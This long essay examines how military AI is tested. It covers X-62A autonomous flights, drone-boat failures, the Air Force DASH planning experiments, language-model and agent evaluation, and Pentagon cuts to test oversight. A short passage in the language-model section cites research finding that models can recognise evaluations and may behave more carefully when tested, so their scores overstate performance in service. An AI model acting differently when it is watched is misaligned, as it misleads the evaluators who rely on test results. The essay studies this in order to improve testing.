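The flights of December 2022 set a live aircraft against constructive, or computer-simulated, opponents. In a trial like this, a computer sends the agent the simulated enemy's position, and the enemy reacts to the real aircraft's movements. The real airframe, delays and weather all affect the result, but the aircraft cannot collide with its opponent. Testers can add a second enemy without paying for another jet, or use a model of a foreign fighter they could not obtain.

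A simulated enemy behaves only as its designers expect. It creates no wake and gives no radar echo, so the agent receives its position from software instead of having to detect it. A good result is therefore much better evidence of how the aircraft flies than of how it would find and defeat a real opponent.

The guidebook also covers surrogate platforms, vehicles that stand in for the one a force intends to buy. The X-62A is a surrogate for the drones the Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. An agent that flies a modified F-16 well may still need retraining and retesting on a lighter drone with different sensors.

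### New conditions since 2024

In September 2024 the X-62A flew with Guardrails, software that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safety limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the software passed all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Using a human pilot instead of an AI agent was a sensible intermediate step, since a pilot can test one limit at a time and stop. But after 14 successes the failure rate could still be as high as 19%, and a learned agent might combine commands in ways that no pilot would try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing* paired a similar filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation.

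A later trial, Have Remy, put Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion AI on the X-62A. The Aviationist quotes the company as saying that engineers "tested updates in hours" and sent them to the aircraft in the field. Quick software fixes let a team use more of its flights to check corrections, but each version may be tested on very few flights, as happened in 2023. Testers of agents trained by reinforcement learning also cannot rely on the Pentagon's 2024 manual, which excludes such systems.

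The YFQ-44A, an autonomous fighter made by the American company Anduril, first flew in October 2025 (DroneXL, 2025). A mechanical problem had damaged the engine of an Anduril fighter drone before a planned flight that August, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. First flights mainly test whether an aircraft flies and lands safely, so they provide little evidence of how well its software would make decisions in combat.

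*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* describes two programmes that would move testing closer to service conditions and address gaps left by the X-62A's first flights. VENOM is to put autonomy software on F-16s with normal operational equipment, and AIR is to study several agents fighting together with incomplete and uncertain information.

### Three accidents with boats

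In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats off California. The boats ran on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Over a dozen of them stopped, according to The Daily Upside's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. An excerpt from the same report in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* says that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them "dead" in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked through the night, towing boats to shore until nine the next morning.

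It is unclear which inputs the boats rejected. The Daily Upside writes that the boats did not follow their instructions. TBPN Digest (2025), a secondhand summary of comments by Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, reports that he cited a boat that correctly stopped after a faulty command. If the command was faulty, the boats were correct to reject it, and engineers should examine its source. If the command was valid, the fault is in the boats' software. Testers with the logs could find out by sending the same command to one boat in a harbour.

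The number of stopped boats is a poor guide to reliability in either case. If one bad command went to the whole group, a dozen stopped boats would count as a single failure, much as 20 looks on one sortie provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. The problem might disappear entirely with a good command next time, while another bad command might stop all 30 boats.

The Navy said that the exercise was handled safely. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was immediately corrected and checked. Both statements can be true, because crews can handle a dangerous situation well.

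Reuters obtained videos of a July test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies. In the footage, as The Maritime Executive (2025) describes it, the moving boat hits a wave, rides over the other's foredeck and appears to continue on its course. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

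One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. Two other sources said the Pentagon had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

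If the anonymous account is right, the boat and the software could each have passed tests on their own, as the M16's powder did. In April the Navy office responsible for the boats had publicly praised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels. A demonstration shows that a system can work under the conditions its organisers chose, which may not include those that make the connection between two companies' products fail.

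### Is failure the purpose of a trial?

Anduril answered its critics in an essay that Defense Tech Signals identifies as "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built". "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote. DroneXL quotes the company as calling failures, and what engineers learn from them, an "essential and unavoidable" part of development. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, was less conciliatory in an interview with Semafor, saying the criticism came from an industry grumpy about facing disruption.

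The company is right in principle. A developer that never sees a failure is probably testing only easy cases, and it is better to discover a bad command off California than during a war. A military that punished every failed trial would also encourage suppliers to hide problems or avoid difficult conditions.

A failure is useful only if someone records it in enough detail to reproduce it, explains the cause, and repeats the test after the repair. By the developer's account, Shield AI's aggressive gun attacks went through all three stages. In the May exercise, the sailors' report and the boats' logs could provide the record. To show that the exercise had served its purpose, Anduril would also need to identify which command the boats rejected, explain why, and repeat the launch with the same number of boats.

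After two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025, a spokesperson called the incidents Reuters had documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours. She did not give a success rate, and even a precise one could mislead if it mixed easy tests with hard ones. Suppose a company runs 200 boat tests and two fail, a failure rate of 1%. If 199 of the tests used three boats or fewer and the only test with 30 boats failed, the 1% is almost irrelevant to a Navy that wants to launch 30.

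Luckey may be right that stopping was the proper response for a single boat, but a stopped boat is an obstacle to every vessel around it, as the July collision showed. Engineers could have found the bad command more cheaply in a simulator or with two boats in a harbour. They should use large exercises mostly to find faults that appear only at that scale.

### Adding conditions one at a time

The X-62A team introduced new conditions in stages, with simulated opponents before a real one and defensive manoeuvres before nose-to-nose passes. If an agent had behaved safely in defence and then tripped a limit in its first attack, the engineers would have known where to start looking. They also left the safety trips unchanged throughout the programme, so they understood one part of the system well while the rest kept changing.

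In the May exercise, about 30 boats operated at once among other vessels. Thirty boats make 435 pairs that could collide, compared with one in a two-boat trial. If 12 stop, each of the 18 still moving has 12 new obstacles to avoid. When an exercise changes the number of boats, the software configuration, the launching ship and the surrounding traffic together, any of 15 combinations of one or more of those changes could explain a failure. Logs can rule out many of them, but only if the boats recorded the relevant data before they stopped.

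A more gradual programme might start by sending one boat a faulty command to see whether it stops, reports why and accepts a corrected command. The testers could repeat this with two boats, then five, then fifteen, and add other vessels only when the boats could restart reliably. Each boat would also carry an engine cut-off that worked without the autonomy software, as the X-62A's safety trips did. The crew would use it before anyone attached a tow line.

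This approach is slow. The X-62A needed about ten months for 21 flights, and a force in a hurry may not be willing to wait that long for each new condition. Small trials also can't reveal that a radio network fails only when 30 boats transmit together. An enemy won't introduce difficulties one at a time, so an operational test eventually has to combine the boats, the traffic, the weather and the jamming. By then the testers should know that each boat can stop and restart safely. If a dozen still stop unexpectedly, the testers can begin by looking at what changed when the trial grew from fifteen boats to thirty.

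## Language models and planning aids

There is no simple way to check a battle plan, because several different plans may work, a bad one can look sound on paper, and a staff never carries out most of the plans it writes. Testers usually have to ask experienced officers whether each plan would succeed. In 2025 the U.S. Air Force tried to measure how well AI tools could do planning work in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each tool had one narrow job. Armed forces are also adopting language models that will respond to almost any request, and it is much less clear what a test of those models should contain.

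### Three experiments in Las Vegas

In each experiment, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compared the tools' results with those of crews working without them. The figures in the table come from official releases: *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) for the first experiment; *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War) for the second; and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) for the third.

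| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software teams | Four companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team |
| Crews | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Task | Decide which actions are possible and permissible, from attack to rescue | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Write a complete course of action |
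| Speed | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Quality | Errors "on par with human error" | Accuracy on par with people | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |

In its release on the second experiment, the Air Force also described a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid. It predicted that one change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, but gave no result for the corrected version.

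Officials gave very different speedups for the second experiment because they measured different things. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while a crew took 16 minutes to produce three, so the software finished about 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also accounts for the number of plans and gives a speedup of 400 times. The eight seconds covers only writing the plans, which a crew would still have to read.

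Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. An officer who spent one minute reading each of the 300 would need five hours. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a crew would look only at the first few, and testers should report how many of those were workable. That result could differ widely from the share of all the plans that were workable, because it also depends on how well the tool ranks them.

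The 6,000 solutions also do not amount to a large test, because plans for the same problem share the same target, aircraft and map. If the correlation between those plans is 0.2, then by the drone testers' formula, 300 plans for one problem provide about as much information as five independent plans, and all 6,000 from the hour provide about as much as 100.

### What the 97% compares

The second and third experiments seem to give opposite results. Claude said in September 2025 that the plans from the second "weren't necessarily completely viable", but the best tool in the third scored twice as high as the crews. The tools may well have improved, since many of the same companies took part in both. But the task also changed, from choosing a weapon to writing a whole plan, and so did its difficulty for the people doing it.

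Ohlund explained some of this in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training, involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. The crews had one hour to solve them and had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced joint staff would do with its own equipment.

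The 97% also depended partly on human work. Crews and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In operational use, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, so a fair comparison would include those hours in the tool's planning time.

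The Air Force also compared the best tool with people in general. Suppose seven tools each produce workable plans 85% of the time, and testers score each tool on 20 independent plans. The chance that at least one tool gets 19 or more right is about 74%, so the winner's score would probably exaggerate its quality. Retesting only the winning tool on new problems would correct this.

The chance of ending up with a workable plan can be higher than the share of plans that work. If a crew writes three plans and each independently has a 48% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. Officers who can recognise a workable plan will therefore end up with one much more than 48% of the time, but the extra plans are of little use if they cannot.

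Some known weaknesses received little testing in the third experiment. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said that a tool in the second experiment might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A tool could have scored 97% in the third experiment and still make that mistake, because, according to Henley, the simulation could not fully model weather and the organisers had to announce effects such as airfield closures and delays manually. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, but the tools drew on a small set of documents that people had already checked, which makes invented facts less likely.

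Scripted problems omit weather, and whoever writes them has already identified the problem, described it and supplied the relevant data. In a war, a crew may not notice a problem for an hour, or an enemy who knows which data the tool reads may send false reports. Judging a plan viable is also a weaker test than carrying it out against an opponent who responds.

During 45-minute simulations in the second experiment, the developers often sat beside the battle managers who would test their software, and they changed the tools in response to the managers' comments. This is a good way to develop software, but it fits the tools to those crews and that kind of scenario. An operational test would need new crews and problems written by people the developers had never met.

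The first experiment had a similar weakness in the order of its trials. The crews worked without the tools first and then used them on "similar but not identical" scenarios, so practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain. Having half the crews start with the tools would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

### Do people and software do better together?

Dr Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that teams of people and machines will outperform either working alone. She may be right, but the published scores do not test this. They mostly cover plans from the software and plans from unaided people, and do not include the plans that crews finally chose with the software's help.

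Suppose a tool's first recommendation is right 90% of the time. A crew reviews it, corrects half of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly replaces 5% of the right ones. The team is then right

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 90.5% of the time,

which is hardly better than the tool alone. If the crew is in a hurry and corrects only a fifth of the errors, the figure drops to 87.5%, and the team does worse than its software. The result depends on whether people can recognise the tool's mistakes, and Claude described those mistakes as subtle. A test therefore needs three groups, one with people only, one with software only and one with both, working on problems of equal difficulty. Testers should score the final decision in each.

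Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces could carry out. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which rules of engagement changed during the scenario and government software compared runs with and without each company's tool. Ohlund said the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to war but harder to score. The release gives no figures for speed or workable plans.

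### Requests that nobody listed

The DASH organisers at least knew what each tool was for. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI systems on its classified networks. According to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026), the systems are meant to help combine data, understand a situation and make decisions. Those purposes could cover thousands of different tasks. In a single morning, an analyst might ask a model to summarise intercepted messages, translate a manual and write a program to sort ship movements.

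The inputs also vary more than the tasks. Two officers who want the same summary will word their requests differently and attach different documents. Each reads the first answer before typing the next request, so the model's answers partly determine its later inputs. A vehicle detector lacks this feedback, because its label for one frame of video does not change the next frame.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, notes that testers may be unable to try all foreseeable uses and conditions. It defines assurance as confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk while it operates within a defined scope. A general-purpose model doesn't come with such a scope, so somebody has to write one.

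The model can also change while the users, their prompts and their interface stay the same. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other models. A unit that had spent months learning how to word requests for Claude would have to learn again, and its test results for Claude would be of little use in predicting how the replacement performs. Ordinary updates from one supplier cause a milder form of the same problem. Testers should keep their prompts so they can rerun them on each new version.

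Commercial developers find many faults through customers' questions and complaints, but secrecy can cut off this source. The Pentagon's May announcement, in Noury's account, gives the networks' classification levels and the systems' purposes but no terms for suppliers' access to prompts and outputs. If a supplier can read the prompts, testers cannot use them as an independent test dataset for that supplier's next model. If it can't, the government has to find the faults itself and describe them without revealing secrets. A tester could replace the real names and places in a prompt that produced an error and send the supplier the new version, but should first check that the error still occurs, because an obscure place name may have caused it.

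### One prompt, several answers

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A single run cannot show this variation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always right on 80% of prompts, always wrong on the others | Right 80% of the time on every prompt |
| Score from one run of each prompt | 80% | 80% |
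| Prompts right on all five of five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Prompts right on at least three of five runs | 80% | 94% |

A user who asks each question once will get the same share of right answers from both models, but their faults need different remedies. Asking model B each question five times and taking the most common answer would raise its accuracy to 94%. The same method would not improve model A's accuracy. Testers of model A should look for what the failed prompts have in common, and perhaps exclude that kind of request from the operating envelope.

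Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more prompts. Let n be the number of prompts and k the number of runs of each. If V₁ is the variance in the success rate from prompt to prompt, and V₂ the average variance between runs of one prompt, then

variance of the average score = (V₁ + V₂/k)/n.

Suppose testers can grade 1,000 answers. If a model gets the same result every time it runs a given prompt, running 1,000 prompts once gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but running 200 prompts five times gives about 5.5, because the repeat runs add no information. If the model's results vary as much between runs of one prompt as between different prompts, the margin is about 2.5 points under both plans. Testers don't know beforehand which kind of model they have, so they could run most prompts once and a random sample many times. They should also reword some prompts, because a model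 can answer two versions of the same question differently even with randomness turned off.

Grading often takes the most work. A summary of ten reports has no single correct wording, so specialists might list the facts it must contain and the errors that would make it dangerous. Two specialists should separately grade the same sample of answers to see how often they disagree. A second language model can grade thousands of answers with little human work, but testers need to check its grades against the specialists' because it may miss the same errors as the model under test.

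### Where the test prompts come from

Testers can assemble prompts in four main ways.

| Source | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Cheap, and comparable between models | Little resemblance to military work |
| Tasks written by specialists | Relevant, with answers that experts have agreed | Uses the specialists did not foresee |
| Prompts logged in earlier use | Real wording and a real mix of tasks | New situations, and requests people gave up making |
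| Trials with real users | Measure the person and model together | Few cases, and users who know they are in a trial |

A public benchmark is a published set of questions that developers use to compare models. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* objects that well-known benchmarks such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding and HellaSwag use static questions, whereas military staff face live and uncertain decisions. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Withholding the questions makes them harder to prepare for, but does not make them more like an intelligence analyst's work.

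Specialists can write test tasks for a particular mission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon lead its own tests of mission-specific abilities and continue them after it buys a system. But specialists tend to write complete, well-spelled requests about the problems they consider important, while a tired lieutenant may paste in half a message and ask what it means. Specialists from one school or headquarters may also agree on an answer that officers elsewhere would reject.

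The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) has found that the first version of such a test is usually wrong. Its slide deck *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) advises testers to save some data because they will almost certainly divide it badly between training and testing the first time. The slides give a similar warning about the first choice of measures. A team that uses all its prompts in the first month will have no fresh ones for testing the corrected version.

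Logged prompts solve the problem of unnatural wording and show how often people make each kind of request in peacetime. That mix may change in a crisis, when the model's performance matters most. Suppose a model is right on 95% of summaries, 90% of translations and 50% of plans. If the logs contain 70% summaries, 25% translations and 5% plans, its expected score is 91.5%. In a crisis, the same staff might ask for 30% summaries, 20% translations and 50% plans, and the score would fall to 71.5%.

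The logs also omit requests that users had stopped making. If the old model was bad at reading maps, people will have learned not to give it maps, and a replacement could pass a test built from their prompts without being tested on any. Maven's confirmed alerts similarly omit the vehicles the detector missed. Interviewing users about what they gave up on would recover some of the missing prompts.

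Only trials with users can show whether people notice a wrong answer. CDAO concluded that generative AI had made it even more vital to evaluate the person and the AI together. Testers could give the model to a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts for a week, then have graders score everyone's reports without knowing who had used it. The trial would still cover only that week's events, and analysts who know they are in a trial may check answers more carefully than they would months into a war.

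The four sources work best together. Logs can supply the ordinary requests, and specialists can add rare ones where a mistake by the model would do the most harm. Testers would then use the expensive trials on tasks where the model's errors are hardest to notice.

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which could make scores from any of these sources misleading. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use well above chance, though less accurately than people could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that this had become more common. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it is more careful when a prompt looks artificial, its test score will overstate its performance in service, and adding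 more artificial prompts won't help. Prompts with the untidy wording and attachments of real requests should reduce the problem.

### A shared evaluation system

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to build a common testing system under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), they wanted a harness, which is software that connects to any supplier's model, gives it tasks, scores the results and keeps monitoring it. They also wanted a method for writing government benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work.

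The harness has to run on networks with no outside connection, so agencies could test a model on secret documents without sending the documents to its supplier. It should also simulate communications failures and run automated attacks using hostile prompts. The notice calls for comparisons of people alone, AI alone and both together, which would supply the results missing from DASH. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, also quotes a requirement that the system give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors".

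The benchmarks should break a mission into measurable tasks and define a good score. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that they should use open models, which anyone can download, to set fair baselines. This is sensible because the agencies can keep an unchanged copy of an open model. If its score drops on a new set of tasks, the new tasks are harder. If only a commercial model's score drops, the supplier has probably made that model worse at the tasks.

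A harness like this would be most useful for retesting. When a supplier issues a new version, testers could run several thousand tasks overnight and see which results had changed. Fast retesting matters more now that the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release. The harness would not show whether the tasks resembled the ones users will bring. The government also wants a system that serves many programmes. A general harness can run specialised benchmarks, but officials short of time may reuse a benchmark written for another agency's mission because it is already installed.

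The request for "gaming resistance" addresses the risk that suppliers will tune their models to the test tasks. They can do this without seeing the questions if they receive scores on the same tasks for every new version. Testers would need to keep adding new tasks, as with the manual's independent test dataset. Proposals were due on 24 March, and neither office appears to have announced an award by early October.

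### Bounded missions for agents

Language models are even harder to test when they act as agents, which carry out a task in many steps, choosing sources and using other software. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine what conclusions tests could support about such systems. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions that hold less well for agents.

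Testers cannot specify all of an agent's inputs, because the agent selects many of them itself when it decides which database to search or which sensor to consult. They also cannot assume that the system will stay the same between the test and its use. An agent with a memory may behave differently after a month of work, even if nobody has installed an update. Agents can also create other agents after the test is over, and a group of agents may fail in ways that none of its members did alone.

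Small error rates can add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any error ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step task correctly about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). In practice, an agent may notice a mistake and recover, or it may base later steps on a false report. Multiplying the scores for single steps can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the success rate, so testers have to run whole tasks.

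Richard and colleagues argue for narrow claims about an agent within a bounded mission envelope, because they do not think existing evidence can support a broad claim that it is safe and effective. For example, an air force might want an agent to reroute refuelling aircraft when an airfield closes. The envelope might limit the agent to one region, at most 12 aircraft and five named data sources, and bar it from sending orders or creating other agents. Testers could then close different airfields, cut off each data source in turn and plant false weather reports. They would still test only a sample of cases, but they could describe the set it was drawn from.

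The paper combines the envelope with three other kinds of evidence. The first is whether the agent's steps were correct as well as its final plan, because an agent that read last week's weather might still reach a good plan by luck. The second concerns limits that software enforces while the agent runs. A separate program could reject any plan that leaves an aircraft short of fuel, much as the X-62A's safety trips disconnected an AI pilot near a limit. The third is how much the agent's behaviour varies when it repeats the same task. If it produces a sound plan in 19 runs out of 20 and strands an aircraft in the other, an average score hides the failure, which is the result a commander most needs to know about.

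The evidence should also have an expiry date or condition, and a named person should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the refuelling agent, approval might lapse when the supplier changes the model, when someone connects a sixth data source or after three months of accumulated memory. Kapusta and colleagues similarly make any declaration that a system is assured depend on continuing work to keep it so.

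A bounded mission is easier to test than a general assistant, but it gives up much of what makes a general-purpose model attractive. An armed force might need dozens of bounded missions, each with its own test, and a commander in an emergency will be tempted to use the refuelling agent for something else. Ordinary software can enforce some boundaries, such as the list of data sources, but a boundary such as "routine weather" is much harder to enforce, for the same reason that a vehicle detector cannot be relied on to report unfamiliar pictures. Richard and colleagues also say that their narrower claims depend on methods that are not yet mature, and they did not assess whether people could supervise such agents effectively.

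In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), written for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, Powell and Oswald suggested a standard system card for AI that national security bodies buy from outside suppliers. The card would give agencies a record of a system's performance, security, supply chain, legal position and ethical risks. A supplier can provide most of this information without learning how an agency will use the system.

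The agency would still have to compare the card with its own operating envelope. A figure such as "Accuracy 94%" would be almost useless without the version tested, the source of the prompts and the number of times each prompt was run. Even a full card depends on tests that the supplier chose and may have an interest in presenting well, so the agency should repeat some of them on its own network with prompts the supplier has never seen.

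## Speed against independent testing: the Pentagon's changes of 2025 and 2026

Repeating a supplier's tests takes time and skilled staff. Since 2025 the Pentagon has aimed to deploy new AI models within weeks of their release, and it has cut most of the civilian posts in the office that oversees operational tests. The officials behind these changes expect soldiers to find faults by using the software, while critics want independent testers to find them first.

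### The case for fielding first

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

Hegseth's argument starts from the fact, familiar to testers, that nobody can list the inputs in advance. In a speech that month (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*), he criticised the old way of developing weapons for the "hubris" of assuming that people can easily predict the future. His strategy calls for continuous field experiments, in which operators use the software, developers collect feedback "within days not years", and updates go out faster than an enemy can adapt. Project Maven's history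 gives this some support, since a test held a year before Russia invaded Ukraine would probably not have included pictures of Russian tank columns.

Delaying a program for testing can also endanger troops, because a platoon that it would have warned of an ambush goes without the warning. Hegseth said in November 2025, according to Military Times, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase wastes money or does not work, and operational risk is the danger to forces in the field. The trade makes sense if a failed project only wastes money, but a faulty product also increases operational risk if it reaches a unit that relies on it.

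Software is also easier to repair than hardware. The Pentagon had to order changes to every service's M16 rifles, but a developer can send a corrected program to every connected unit in a day. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to learn faster from failure, and he complained in his speech that a department that does not accept failure never learns.

### The board and the 30-day aim

The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. The board cannot waive an operational test that the law requires, but it could presumably waive the 2024 AI testing manual's rule that testers withhold a dataset from the developer, because the manual is department policy.

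Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries that would let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy sets this aim for all models, whether they draft letters or help plan strikes. War on the Rocks, in an essay that supports removing barriers, calls this a requirement to adopt models within 30 days, which is stronger than the strategy's wording. According to the essay, however, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 did mandate deployment within a month.

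Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Usage is easy to count, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because officers may consult a fast, fluent assistant many times a day without noticing its mistakes. Measuring the effect on missions properly would require checking outcomes, which is much of the work of a test.

The strategy gave its seven leading projects six months to show first results. According to War on the Rocks, the department missed the July deadline and has not commented on the projects' status. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether faster experiments have led to faster learning.

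Testing may also account for only a small part of the delay. According to the same essay, approving a system's security can take 12 to 18 months, and an engineer's security clearance takes most of a year. Testers could often run a one-month trial during those waits without delaying the system.

### The case for testing first

When testers miss a fault, the users suffer the consequences. American soldiers in Vietnam learned about the M16's problems when their rifles jammed. A developer can correct a targeting program quickly, but the correction can't help people a force has already killed by mistake.

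Developers and programme offices also have an interest in good results. A company wants its next contract, and the strategy requires each project's leader to report progress every month. Even without being dishonest, they can distort the evidence by trying the system in favourable conditions. Congress has worried about this before. According to a later report in Military Times, it put the operational test office in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, following allegations that Army officials had deceived members about how well an armoured troop carrier, the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, performed. In live-fire testing, testers fire real munitions at a vehicle.

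Feedback from the field is only useful if users know when the software is wrong. Confirming Maven's alerts, for example, did not show which vehicles it had missed. Unless someone records the inputs and establishes the ground truth, a year of use may produce little more than an impression that the tool is helpful.

Some defenders of testing deny that it slows adoption. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". According to War on the Rocks, commanders field only systems that have passed tests they trust. This is probably true of many commanders in peacetime, but a commander who is losing a battle may accept an untested tool.

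### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop any function that the law did not require or that duplicated other work, which he projected would save $300 million a year. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to a Military Times report on an audit that GAO published in June 2026. Other accounts put the cut at about half or at 74%, probably because they count staff differently or at different dates.

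| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 | 45 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The last row is only a rough guide to workload, because some of the staff do not assess programmes. The staff cuts did not cause all of the fall in the number of programmes. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office had decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

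Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, unfamiliar ones, or both. They reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise. The office also closed its emerging technologies directorate, though it created new units for cyber and space. When work stopped on a support contract, the office had poorer access to test data for about two months.

Oversight is thinnest on a fast purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of about 110 active projects on this route, and action officers feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid operational tests. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee such projects. This matters for AI because developers of fast-changing software have good reason to prefer a fast route.

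GAO concluded that the loss of staff and expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", but it did not report a confirmed case of harm. The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring, because the testing office is responsible for documenting such shortfalls, and with fewer experts it would probably report fewer of them even if the true number had risen. Some of GAO's evidence came from action officers, who had their own reasons to oppose the cuts, but the staffing records and the length of the list do not depend on their opinions.

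### The withdrawn reports

By August 2026 the office had also taken all its public reports off its website. According to Military Times, readers now need a Pentagon access card, even for reports that had been public for years, although the law requires the office to put its annual reports online. A defence official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth questions about the removal and requested answers by 26 August.

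The official reason is partly sound. An enemy who knows which conditions defeat a sensor can create them, and software can gather scattered mentions of those conditions from thousands of pages in minutes. But foreign governments had years to download the old reports, so removing them probably protects very little. In new reports, the office could keep the exact conditions of a failure secret and still publish the number of trials, whether the test was adequate and whether the system passed.

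The removal also makes the dispute about speed harder to settle, because outside researchers could have used the reports to compare systems the Pentagon fielded quickly with systems it tested first.

### Ten officials and 378 uses of AI

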